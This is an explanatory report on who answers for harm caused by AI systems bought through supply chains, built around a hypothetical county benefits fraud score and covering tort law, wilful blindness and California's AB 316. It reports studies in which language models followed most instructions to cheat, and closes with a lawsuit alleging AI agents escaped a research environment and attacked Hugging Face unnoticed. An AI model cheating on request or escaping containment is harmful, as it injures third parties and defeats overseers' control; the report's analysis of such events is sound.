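# Who is responsible when no one admits to understanding an AI system: developers, integrators and deployers

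## The parties to an AI decision and what each can answer for

Public agencies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide, or to help their staff decide, who keeps a welfare benefit, who gets a loan and which applicant reaches an interview. The organisation making the decision often buys the system from another company, which may have built it on a third company's model. Hopkins (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, calls these networks of outsourced models, data and tools AI supply chains. They lack the modular parts and backups that would help people find, isolate and correct a failure.

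When an AI system harms someone, each organisation involved can say, sometimes truthfully, that it did not know what the others knew. American state governments have made this argument about software they bought. *AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) sums up the general position as "we cannot be responsible for something we don't understand". Whether the argument succeeds depends on several bodies of law and on what "responsible" means. The difficulty is older than AI, and philosophers call it the problem of many hands. So many people shape an outcome that it becomes extremely hard to trace it fairly to any one of them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes AI as making this problem worse.

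### Developer, integrator and deployer

The developer creates the model or core software. The integrator builds that model into a system for a particular use, or configures it for a customer. The deployer is the agency or company that uses the system to make or support decisions about people. One company can hold two of these roles, and a system can have several integrators. This report uses "vendor" when a source does not specify whether a supplier is a developer or an integrator.

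Other sources name the parties differently. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts AI incidents by the Act's definitions, treats a public body that uses a system on other people as the deployer. But Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" for the company in the middle of the supply chain and "user" for the organisation at the end, so a statement about deployers' duties can refer to different parties in different papers.

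Reed and colleagues, who work on technology law at Queen Mary University of London, describe what each party knows. The developer knows the model's limitations and its known ways of failing, but not how anyone will use it. The integrator adapts the model to the setting where the harm occurs, and is often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The deployer understands its own use best, and so knows what harm a failure would do, but may never hear of weaknesses that the developer found. No party knows all of this, and Reed and colleagues conclude that a regulator who puts every duty on one party makes it liable for things it neither knows about nor controls. That is a fair enough complaint between companies, but it offers less to the person affected by the decision, who knew less than any of them and controlled nothing.

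How much a developer can foresee also depends on what it sells. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, contrast software for a single task, such as credit scoring or tenant screening, with general-purpose models. A developer of task-specific software often works alongside its customer, so both know or could foresee the likely harms. The developer of a general-purpose model may have no way of predicting how buyers will use it. Similarly, the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone. Wang and colleagues still do not excuse developers of general-purpose models, because a few of them control the core components on which everyone downstream relies.

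### An invented example: the county fraud score

In a hypothetical case, a developer makes a model that extracts data from scanned documents but sometimes misreads the dates on pay stubs. An integrator licenses the model and builds a fraud-detection product that compares the pay dates with the income each benefit recipient reported for each month, and converts mismatches into a fraud score. A county agency buys the product and stops benefits based on the score.

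Suppose a recipient earned nothing in April and told the agency so. Her last pay stub is dated 3/4, meaning March 4. The model reads it as April 3, so the software finds April wages she did not report, and the agency stops her benefits.

The agency has 50,000 recipients, and the score flags 2,000 of them. Of those flagged, 800, or two in five, have done nothing wrong. Each of them loses $2,500, for a total wrongful loss of $2 million.

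| Party | What it controls | What it can see | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trains, tests and documents the model | The model's errors in its own tests | That anyone uses the model to detect fraud |
| Integrator | The scoring rules and the instructions to the customer | The rules and the developer's documentation | That agency staff will skip review |
| Deployer (the county agency) | The review step and the decision to stop benefits | Each recipient's file and complaints | How the software makes the score |

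All three are telling the truth, but their ignorance differs in kind. Although the agency cannot see how the score was calculated, any caseworker who opened the file and read the pay stub would have found the mistake without understanding the software.

### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated several senses of "responsibility", and Porter and colleagues adapt his list to AI. For the recipient who has lost her benefits, four questions matter: who caused the loss, who is to blame for it, who owes her an explanation, and who owes her compensation.

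Everyone in the chain helped cause the recipient to lose her benefits. Porter and colleagues use a test known as NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The misread date, the scoring rule and the agency's decision to act without looking at the stub make up such a set. If any one of them had been absent, the recipient would have kept her benefits. A party only has to be a cause, not the most important one, so the test rules nobody out in a case like this. It gives an investigator little more than a list of organisations to question.

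According to Porter and colleagues, an actor that causes an outcome is morally responsible for it only if it could in practice have chosen otherwise, did not act in ignorance, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Others may then hold it to account if it also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. On this account, ignorance can excuse a developer that had no reason to expect anyone to stop benefits based on its model's output. It is a weaker excuse for an agency that skipped the one step that would have caught the error.

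Blame also often falls on the person closest to the failure. Porter and colleagues describe the "moral crumple zone", in which a front-line worker takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, and the "liability sink", in which the same worker bears the legal consequences. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment, but she alone was held criminally liable despite well-documented engineering failures. In the county office, the caseworker who clicked "approve" is in the equivalent position.

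A party can owe an explanation for a decision without being at fault, since public law can require an agency to give reasons for correct decisions as well as wrong ones. The recipient needs to know why her payments stopped, in enough detail to dispute the decision. If the agency tells her that it thinks she earned wages on April 3, she can produce the pay stub the same afternoon. But the agency deals with her while the integrator holds the scoring rule, so the party that owes the explanation may be unable to give it.

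Compensation covers the $2,500 and perhaps the consequences of losing it. Porter and colleagues treat causation and a legal duty as necessary but not sufficient for liability. A party can cause a loss, and even deserve blame for it, without being legally liable. Some rules also make a blameless party pay.

These four senses concern harm that has already happened. Oversight responsibility begins earlier. It is the duty to check how a system behaves, correct it, explain its decisions and answer for harm when the checking fails. It is part of what Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a position. They propose four criteria for assigning such duties well: the duty should be clearly stated, suited to the context, achievable with the capabilities and support the holder has, and compatible with the holder's other duties. A county that tells one caseworker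 to review 2,000 flags in a week and also clear the backlog fails the last two criteria.

The same criteria apply between organisations. *Regulating AI Agents* cites evidence that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users, and warns that this undermines risk management when the party responsible lacks practical control. In the county case, the developer is best placed to test how the model reads dates, the integrator to check a sample of flagged files before it sells the score, and the agency to open the file before it stops payments. A contract that assigned all three checks to the agency would give it two that it cannot perform.

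### How responsibility can vanish, shift or spread

Responsibility for a harm disappears if no one owes the injured person an explanation or compensation. It shifts if the party that pleads ignorance owes her neither but another party does, and it is shared if several parties each owe her something. Causation and blame are poor tests of whether responsibility has disappeared, because causation is nearly always present and she can still be owed an explanation or compensation when no one is to blame.

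One of these debts can exist without the other. An agency might owe the recipient reasons for its decision even though no one owes her the $2,500. What the parties owe one another is a separate question. If the integrator has promised to reimburse the agency, that promise determines which of them bears the loss but does not affect whether the recipient has a claim.

Some writers doubt that responsibility can vanish. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that the layers of an AI system affect how much responsibility each party bears but do not eliminate it. In its example, a chatbot runs each web search independently, so it cannot connect a prompt about a school shooting with later searches for a particular school's map and for local gun shops. Responsibility then shifts from the developer of the underlying model toward the designer of the chat interface, who removed the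 memory between turns and released the product without safeguards. Porter and colleagues argue that duties cannot legitimately be said to transfer to an AI system, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. Unless responsibility can "simply evaporate", it must trace back to people and institutions.

This is persuasive as ethics, but as a description of law it assumes the point in dispute, since courts sometimes leave the injured person to bear the loss. Wang and colleagues make the more modest practical claim that oversight can work as long as someone is liable in the end. They add that the boundaries between parties become unclear once one company has fine-tuned or adapted another's model, because no one can cleanly separate the result into its original parts. A court then has to work out who changed what and how each change relates to the harm, which makes a lawsuit longer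 and more expensive. A person with $2,500 at stake is unlikely to pay for that inquiry on her own, so she may recover nothing even if she is legally owed the money.

### Negligence, strict liability and vicarious liability

In tort law, the law of civil wrongs, negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. Under a standard California instruction, jurors consider how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

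Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, which leaves a gap for the 800 recipients, who lost only money. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions because of its developer's negligence and defrauds a consumer. Under settled doctrine, no one is liable to the consumer in negligence. He calls this the remedial black-hole problem and wants courts to widen the duty of care. Until they do, the developer and the integrator might defeat a negligence claim for the $2 million without saying what they knew.

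English lawyers are more optimistic. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* in July 2026 to set out how existing law applies to AI. Whittaker, a lawyer who served on the taskforce's expert group, writes in a summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. The integrator of a fraud score is therefore more exposed to liability than the developer of a document reader, because wrongly stopped benefits are the obvious harm from a faulty fraud score.

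Strict liability can hold a party responsible even if it took every reasonable precaution. Its most relevant form covers defective products, where the claimant still has to prove the defect and the harm. Whether this form applies to an AI system depends largely on whether software counts as a product. Whittaker reports that pure software probably falls outside the English statute, and Ramakrishnan reports that no state court in the United States has clearly resolved the question.

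Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong because of their relationship, usually employment. Open Casebook explains that an employee's wrong becomes the company's, even if the company did nothing wrong itself, provided the employee acted within the scope of the job. If a caseworker carelessly skipped a review that county rules required, the county could be vicariously liable, leaving aside the immunities that protect governments from suit. If managers told staff to skip review, the county itself is at fault. Neither ground makes the county liable for the score itself. The English taskforce reasons that no one can be vicariously liable for what an AI system does, because the system is not a legal person, but that a party with a nondelegable duty, such as a hospital trust's duty to its patients, cannot escape liability by blaming a developer's defective tool.

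SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that victims have remedies even without a special AI liability statute. But the taskforce's statement excludes the use of AI by public authorities, and Porter and colleagues' framework also leaves out public law. The county agency is a public authority, so the recipient's claims to notice, reasons and a hearing arise under public law, without anyone first having to prove that the agency was careless.

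## How developers, integrators and deployers come not to know

A recipient who gets a hearing can ask why her benefits stopped, but the agency can tell her only what it knows. Its ignorance may be unavoidable, because no one can yet explain the model's output. It may be avoidable, because a test, a question or a record would have prevented it. Or it may be cultivated, because someone gains from not finding out. Cultivated ignorance is usually avoidable too, but is distinguished by this motive.

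Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, argues that people have an obligation to find something out when the evidence is easy to get and would let a well-meaning person act better. The county agency's case easily meets both conditions. At 15 minutes a file, reading all 2,000 flagged files takes 500 hours, or about three months of one caseworker's time. At $40 an hour, that costs $20,000, against wrongful losses of $2 million. A spot check would have been enough to reveal the problem. Two in five flags were wrong, so ten files picked at random would have only a 0.6 percent chance (0.6 to the tenth power) of containing no wrongful flag.

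Now suppose the county pays the integrator a tenth of the benefits it stops. The 800 wrongful flags earn the integrator $200,000, which it would lose if anyone checked them. In both versions of the story, an investigator would later find that nobody had run a test. To show that someone stayed ignorant on purpose, she would need evidence of motive, such as the payment clause or a memo turning down an audit.

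### Where the gaps come from

Ignorance caused by model opacity comes closest to being unavoidable. If a caseworker asks a large language model why it read a pay stub as it did, the model will produce a plausible explanation, but Reed and colleagues caution that this explanation may have no connection to the truth. AI agents are even harder to understand. A person sets the goal, but the software chooses the steps and sometimes brings in other AI systems, so developers cannot list in advance everything an agent will do.

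Opacity hides the reason for an error, but anyone can still count the errors. Not everything in the chain is opaque, either, since whoever wrote the integrator's scoring rule could explain it in a sentence.

When the public cannot see the rule a simple program follows, trade secrecy is a more likely reason than technical complexity. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay on open-government law, distinguishes technical opacity from legal and political opacity, which can affect even simple programs. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records that a federal agency "controls". A common reading of that word excludes software the agency only licenses. A separate exemption protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Some governments also promise vendors that they will not treat the software as an ordinary public record.

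Such gaps are older than AI. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, NASA received dozens of requests under the Act. According to the Knight Institute essay, none of the requesters could obtain the records of United Space Alliance, the private contractor with major responsibility for the shuttle. AI has widened the gap. The essay cites a study of 157 federal agency uses of AI, nearly half of which involved commercial vendors.

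A vendor knows its own trade secrets, so an agency could make access to them a condition of buying. An agency that promises secrecy instead helps keep the public ignorant, even if its own staff can see how the system works. Lawsuits by Houston teachers and Idaho benefit recipients involved this kind of secrecy, and some contracts also restrict testing.

Often there is little to disclose. In *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Brauneis and Goodman tried to find out how local governments used six predictive algorithms. Crawford and Schultz quote their conclusion that governments "simply did not have many records" of how the algorithms were developed and put into use. In some cases contractors had records but never handed them over, and in others nobody had made any. A government can ask a contractor for existing records, but it can't recover records that were never made. If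 the integrator kept no log of which version of the document reader ran in April, neither the agency nor a court can reconstruct it, even though keeping the log would have taken little effort.

Knowledge is also lost when a tool moves to a new place. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which forecasts child abuse and neglect, belongs to one Pennsylvania county, but Crawford and Schultz cite a report that child-protection agencies around the country had taken an interest in it. An agency that copies a tool gets the software without the years of argument about what it should measure. Suppose the integrator in the county example wrote its rule for a state that counts wages in the month the employer pays them, then sold it in a state that counts them in the month the worker earns them. The rule would flag a worker who earned wages in March, received them on April 3 and correctly reported them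 for March, even if the model read every date accurately. The two states would have caught the error in one phone call, but only if someone at the second agency knew enough to make it.

Outsourcing reduces the chance that such a person exists. Crawford and Schultz observe that it often leaves officials without any real understanding of how a system works or what risks it carries. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, describe two waves of this loss in the US federal government. Contracting out first replaced public employees with private ones, and AI now replaces both with privately developed systems. They value career civil servants partly because these staff can warn lawmakers about a problem while there is still time to act. Goodwin works for a group that campaigns for stronger regulation, and the essay has no measurements to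 support its argument. Still, an agency that has lost the staff who understood a programme's rules has also lost the people most likely to find a score odd, and it ends up trusting the score because it has no other way to judge the case.

At the other end of the chain, the developer cannot see what its customers do. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reaches federal agencies through several intermediaries, including the data-analysis company Palantir, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock, according to Goodwin and Salem. They add that code written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, looks like any other code, so a company could not realistically certify that no component it relies on was written with the tool.

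Warnings can also fail to get from suppliers to users. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user may never hear of a risk. A supplier may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, the supplier may not know it created the risk, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' products interact. Confidentiality is a choice, and someone usually gains from it. A risk that comes from the interaction may be unforeseeable at launch, but if the agency counts successful appeals and tells its suppliers, their ignorance becomes avoidable after a few months of complaints.

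### Experiments on choosing not to know

Most of these gaps are avoidable, yet people leave them open. Economists have tested whether people avoid an inconvenient fact even when learning it is free. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang had one participant, the "dictator", choose between two payments for herself and an anonymous partner. Option A paid the dictator $6 and the partner $1, while option B paid each of them $5. Spiekermann reports that when dictators could see these figures, 74 percent chose B, the fair option.

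Other dictators had the same payoffs but didn't know their partner's. The partner's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, so that A gave the partner $5 and B only $1. Dictators could find out which with one free click. Of these dictators, 44 percent never clicked, and 86 percent of those took the $6. When the two players' interests conflicted, only 37 percent of dictators chose the fair option, half the share in the open version. Yet three-quarters of those who clicked and found a conflict gave up the extra dollar. Many people, it seems, will act decently if they are shown the facts but won't look for the facts themselves.

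Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, ruled out the possibility that dictators stayed ignorant just because they could not be bothered to click. They gave each dictator two paper folders, one that revealed the partner's payoffs and one that did not. The dictator had to open one of them, so ignorance took as much effort as knowledge, and the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Even so, 53 percent chose ignorance, and fair choices fell from 78 percent to 22 percent. These percentages are rough, because only 27 of the study's 54 students were dictators.

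*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) combines 14 studies built on the same game and finds that 1,492 of 3,332 participants, or 45 percent, avoided the information. The rate varied from 16 to 73 percent across studies. Some experiments, including some in Norway and some involving donations, found no effect. Grossman and Hua also warn that some of the ignorance is due to inattention, so even in a laboratory, avoidable ignorance can be mistaken for cultivated ignorance.

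Researchers disagree about what the game measures. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024) complain in *What's moral wiggle room?* that the original paper never stated its theory precisely and that later researchers have tested different things under one name. Dictators might be protecting their reputation, avoiding guilt, or sincerely thinking that fairness rules are looser when the facts are uncertain. Spiekermann takes this last possibility seriously. If he is right, some people who look away sincerely believe they are within the rules, which would make them harder to reach with an appeal to conscience.

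Another of the 2007 treatments looks more like an AI supply chain. Several dictators decided at once, and the partner got the fair outcome if even one of them chose it. Dictators chose selfishly more often. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues object that this has little to do with hidden information, since a selfish outcome proves that every dictator chose selfishly. They attribute the result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less when others could act instead. That makes the treatment more relevant to the supply chain, because a check by the developer, the integrator or the agency could have saved the recipient's benefits, and each could assume that another would make it.

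### Experiments on delegation

Delegating a decision can also shift the blame for it. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let participants choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or delegate the choice to someone else. Those affected could then punish the people involved. Delegating an unfair choice moved much of the punishment onto the delegate, which gave participants a strong reason to delegate. People may also choose delegates for the outcome they expect. In an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, described in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, participants tended to choose whichever delegate would give away the least.

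Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked whether the way people instruct a machine changes how much they cheat. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six earned six cents whatever the actual roll. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to instruct a simple program to do it. In the second study, of 801 people, those offered the program could decline it. About half accepted, and their results closely matched those of the first study.

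| How the rolls were reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Typed in each result | About 95% |
| By rules | Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| By examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program | About 50% |
| By goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

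Far more people were willing to turn a dial toward profit and leave the lying to the program than to write an explicit lie, such as a rule that turns a two into a six. The figure of 15 percent needs some care, however, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have scored about 14 percent. Köbis and colleagues also analysed the reported die rolls, and their main results held, but the percentages for the different methods are not strictly comparable.

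In a later study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI assistants. They asked the AI assistants for no more cheating than the human ones. In the die game and a similar task about reporting income for tax, human assistants followed between 25 and 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models followed about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax task. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones. But the human refusals matter for a benefits office, because a caseworker who objects to an instruction is a safeguard that disappears when software takes over the job.

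Delegation does not always make conduct worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* finds more cooperation when people delegate to artificial agents in a game where a group must pool enough money to avert a loss. What people delegate, and how, seems to matter more than whether they delegate.

### From laboratory games to organisations

These games involve strangers playing for small sums for a few minutes. In the die-roll study the honest total was 35 cents and the maximum was 60, so nobody could gain more than 25 cents by cheating. A manager deciding whether to audit a fraud score has a budget and a career at stake, and her colleagues may later have to testify about what she knew.

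It is unclear whether these differences make organisations more or less likely than the students to avoid information. Grossman and Hua report that people avoid information less when it is cheap, and audits are not cheap, so organisations may look away more often. The possibility of punishment by a third party can also change how much people avoid information, and public agencies face auditors, journalists and courts. However, Spiekermann points out that a convenient belief is much easier to keep when all of one's colleagues share it. None of the experiments followed a real agency or vendor. They make it plausible that ordinary people would leave a profitable score unexamined without any conspiracy, but they cannot show that a particular organisation did so.

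The results on defaults probably transfer best, because they concern the design of a screen. In one experiment that Grossman and Hua review, ignorance fell sharply when participants had to actively choose whether to see the information, and again when they saw it unless they opted out. An integrator could apply this by showing the scanned pay stub beside the fraud score, so that a caseworker would have to close the image to avoid seeing it. Köbis and colleagues likewise advise against interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction. A fraud product with a single slider marked "recover more" would be such an interface.

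### Claude, Maven and the Minab school strike

A current military case has the same three parties. Anthropic developed Claude, Palantir built it into its platforms, and the Pentagon used those platforms in the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026. Goodwin and Salem confirm this arrangement in general terms. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

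Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Press reports citing US officials blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own inquiry.

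Claude's role in the strike is therefore not established. Amodei's statement fits any of the three kinds of ignorance, depending on what Anthropic could have seen or asked for. That also matters for Anthropic's own rules. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and a developer that cannot observe a use it forbids has to take the customer's word. Palantir's statement is about the evidence so far, which outsiders cannot assess while the Pentagon's findings remain unpublished.

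## When not knowing is a defence in law

How much a plea of ignorance helps a party depends on the rule it allegedly broke. Some rules apply only to people who knew a fact, others also cover people who should have known it, and a few apply regardless of what anyone knew. In the table, the defendant is the county agency that stopped benefits because of a faulty fraud score, and its plea of ignorance gets weaker from top to bottom.

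| Standard | What the claimant must prove | What would prove it against the county |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The defendant knew the fact | An email in which a manager admits that many flags are wrong |
| Wilful blindness | The defendant thought the fact highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it | A manager who suspected as much and cancelled a spot check so that there would be no result |
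| Recklessness | The defendant knew of a substantial and unjustified risk | A manager who read a warning that nobody had tested the score, and used it anyway |
| Negligence | A reasonably careful defendant would have known of the risk and prevented the harm | Evidence that opening ten files would have exposed the problem |
| Strict liability | The harm and the other elements of the claim, but nothing about knowledge | Evidence that the recipient qualified for benefits and the county stopped them |

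Actual knowledge is hard to prove, partly because an organisation has no mind of its own. The recipient has to find someone at the county who knew and whose knowledge a court will attribute to the county. A caseworker who has seen dozens of misread pay stubs may know about the problem, while the manager who renewed the contract has never heard of it.

### Wilful blindness and the copied deep fryer

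The leading American definition of wilful blindness comes from a U.S. Supreme Court patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc., et al. v. SEB S. A* (2011). SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one locally that had no US patent markings and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patent, but did not tell him about the copying. He found no infringement, and Pentalpha began supplying its fryers to Sunbeam, an American competitor of SEB.

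SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and others to infringe its patent. Pentalpha replied that it had not known of the patent until April 1998, when Sunbeam told it about an earlier lawsuit. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that inducing infringement requires knowledge, but that wilful blindness is enough. A defendant is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court could think of no reason for Pentalpha to withhold information from its lawyer except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability".

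The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant.

Both parts of the test could help the county. Suppose a manager knows that the error rate is exactly two in five. She knows that the score harms innocent people, but she would put the chance of a mistake about any one recipient at only 40 percent, which is hard to call a high probability. Much therefore depends on whether the court considers the score as a whole or a single flag. The manager must also have done something to avoid learning the truth. Cancelling a spot check would probably qualify, but never thinking of one would not. Deliberately failing to investigate is a less clear case, but one appeals court decision that the Supreme Court cited treats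 it as enough when the warning signs were strong.

Justice Kennedy, the lone dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge, because a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also doubted that wilful blindness is always as bad as knowledge, and suggested that blame might depend on a person's reasons for not finding out. For example, he thought it was not obvious that a defence lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the stand is as culpable as one who knowingly presents perjury. He would have left the question to legislators, and he noted that jurors can often infer actual knowledge from a defendant's efforts to avoid evidence.

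*Global-Tech* gives the benefit recipient no claim of her own, because she would first need a rule that makes the county's knowledge matter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the case was the first in which the Supreme Court applied wilful blindness to civil patent infringement, and its reasoning may extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

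### What a careful agency would have known

Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a party as knowing because reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. The dispute is then about what the manager should have checked rather than what she believed. This helps the recipient, who can't know what the manager was thinking but can show what was in the files.

A negligence claim uses the same reasoning. A legislative analysis of a 2025 California bill on AI, available in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), gives the example of a software company that cuts costs by not testing how its navigation system handles construction zones. A car using the software then speeds up at a road closure and injures a pedestrian. The company did not know that the software would fail there, but the analysis treats the failure to test as the breach, because any maker of navigation software should expect road closures.

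The county's position is similar, since misreading documents is an obvious risk in software that reads them. The county might still escape liability because of government immunities or the limits on negligence claims for purely financial loss. Individual officials may also have qualified immunity from constitutional claims for damages. But ignorance alone would be a poor defence, because the county could have found the mistake in an afternoon.

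Not knowing is no defence under strict liability. In the fryer case, the jury also found that Pentalpha had infringed the patent directly through its own sales, and direct infringement does not depend on what the infringer knew. If a statute required the county to repay every benefit it wrongly stopped, the recipient would only have to show that she qualified for the money and did not receive it.

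### The price of finding out

A rule that punishes an organisation only for flaws it knows about gives it a reason not to look for them. Suppose the county is about to start using the fraud score, so there are no flagged files to check yet. An outside audit would cost $100,000 and would find any serious flaw. The chance of a serious flaw is 20 percent, a repair would cost $150,000, and an unrepaired flaw would cause $2 million of harm.

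If the county orders the audit, it pays $100,000 for certain and has a 20 percent chance of paying another $150,000, for an expected cost of $130,000. Without the audit, the expected harm is 20 percent of $2 million, or $400,000. The legal rule determines whether the county or the recipients bear that loss.

| Rule | County's expected cost without an audit | County's expected cost with an audit |
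|---|---|---|
| Liability only for known flaws | $0 | $130,000 |
| Liability whether or not the county knew | $400,000 | $130,000 |

If the county is liable only for flaws it knows about, it saves $130,000 by not auditing, and the recipients bear the expected loss of $400,000. Even a free audit would cost the county an expected $30,000, because it would have to repair any flaw it found. If the county is liable whether or not it knows about a flaw, auditing saves it $270,000.

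The doctrine of wilful blindness probably would not change the county's choice. A manager who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a flaw does not believe a flaw is highly probable, and deciding not to buy an audit may not count as a deliberate step to avoid the truth.

A county that never ordered an audit owes nothing in negligence if the court asks only whether managers acted sensibly on what they knew. But it faces the full $400,000 if the court asks whether a careful agency would have ordered an audit and what the audit would have found. The second approach seems right when a precaution costs an expected $130,000 and prevents an expected loss three times as large.

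Even then, each recipient must prove that the flaw existed when the county used the score, that an audit would have found it, and that it caused her to lose her benefits. Without the integrator's version log, she may be unable to prove the first point. The audit costs $130,000 and the harm totals $400,000, so the audit is worth its cost to the county only if the county expects to pay for at least 32.5 percent of the harm. That means 260 of the 800 wrongly flagged recipients recovering their losses in full. If fewer are likely to sue and win, the county still saves money by not auditing.

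These figures assume that the audit never misses a flaw, that repairs always work, that a liable county pays for all the harm, and that managers care only about the county's expected costs. If liability did not depend on knowledge, even an audit that caught only 30 percent of flaws would save the county an expected $11,000. The assumption about managers is more doubtful. It fits a company better than a public agency, whose managers do not pay damages themselves and may worry more about a scandal or this year's budget.

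### California's ban on blaming the AI

The bill behind the navigation example, California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. It added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, which bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, the law firm Baker Botts reads those three verbs as covering the whole supply chain, from the developer of the underlying model to a deployer that can see little of how it works.

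But the statute bars only the defence that the AI acted on its own, so it does not stop defendants from pleading ignorance. They can still raise any other affirmative defence, offer evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that someone else was at fault. The county could not argue that the software stopped the recipient's benefits on its own, but it could argue that it had no way to foresee the misread dates, or that the integrator should have caught them. The integrator could say the same about the developer. Baker Botts also points out that the law does not create strict liability, so the recipient would have to prove every element of her claim.

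Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence about causation or another party's fault. The California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in a June 2025 staff analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)*, that defendants could still present such evidence. Legislators wrote the surviving defences into the bill in September anyway, and the Assembly passed the final version by 78 votes to none.

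The ban may have been unnecessary. The committee's analysis found no defendant that had used the autonomy defence successfully, and its one example of an attempt came from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. The later analysis reproduced by CalMatters calls the California bill "largely preemptive". As of early December 2026, no court appears to have applied the new section in a published ruling.

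Foreseeability is likely to matter more in practice, because the statute still allows arguments about it. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The state alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped OpenAI's research environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days (California Attorney General, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, 2026). The state's lawyers reject talk of "rogue" AI and call the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, they say, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later, which the lawyers cite as evidence of poor monitoring.

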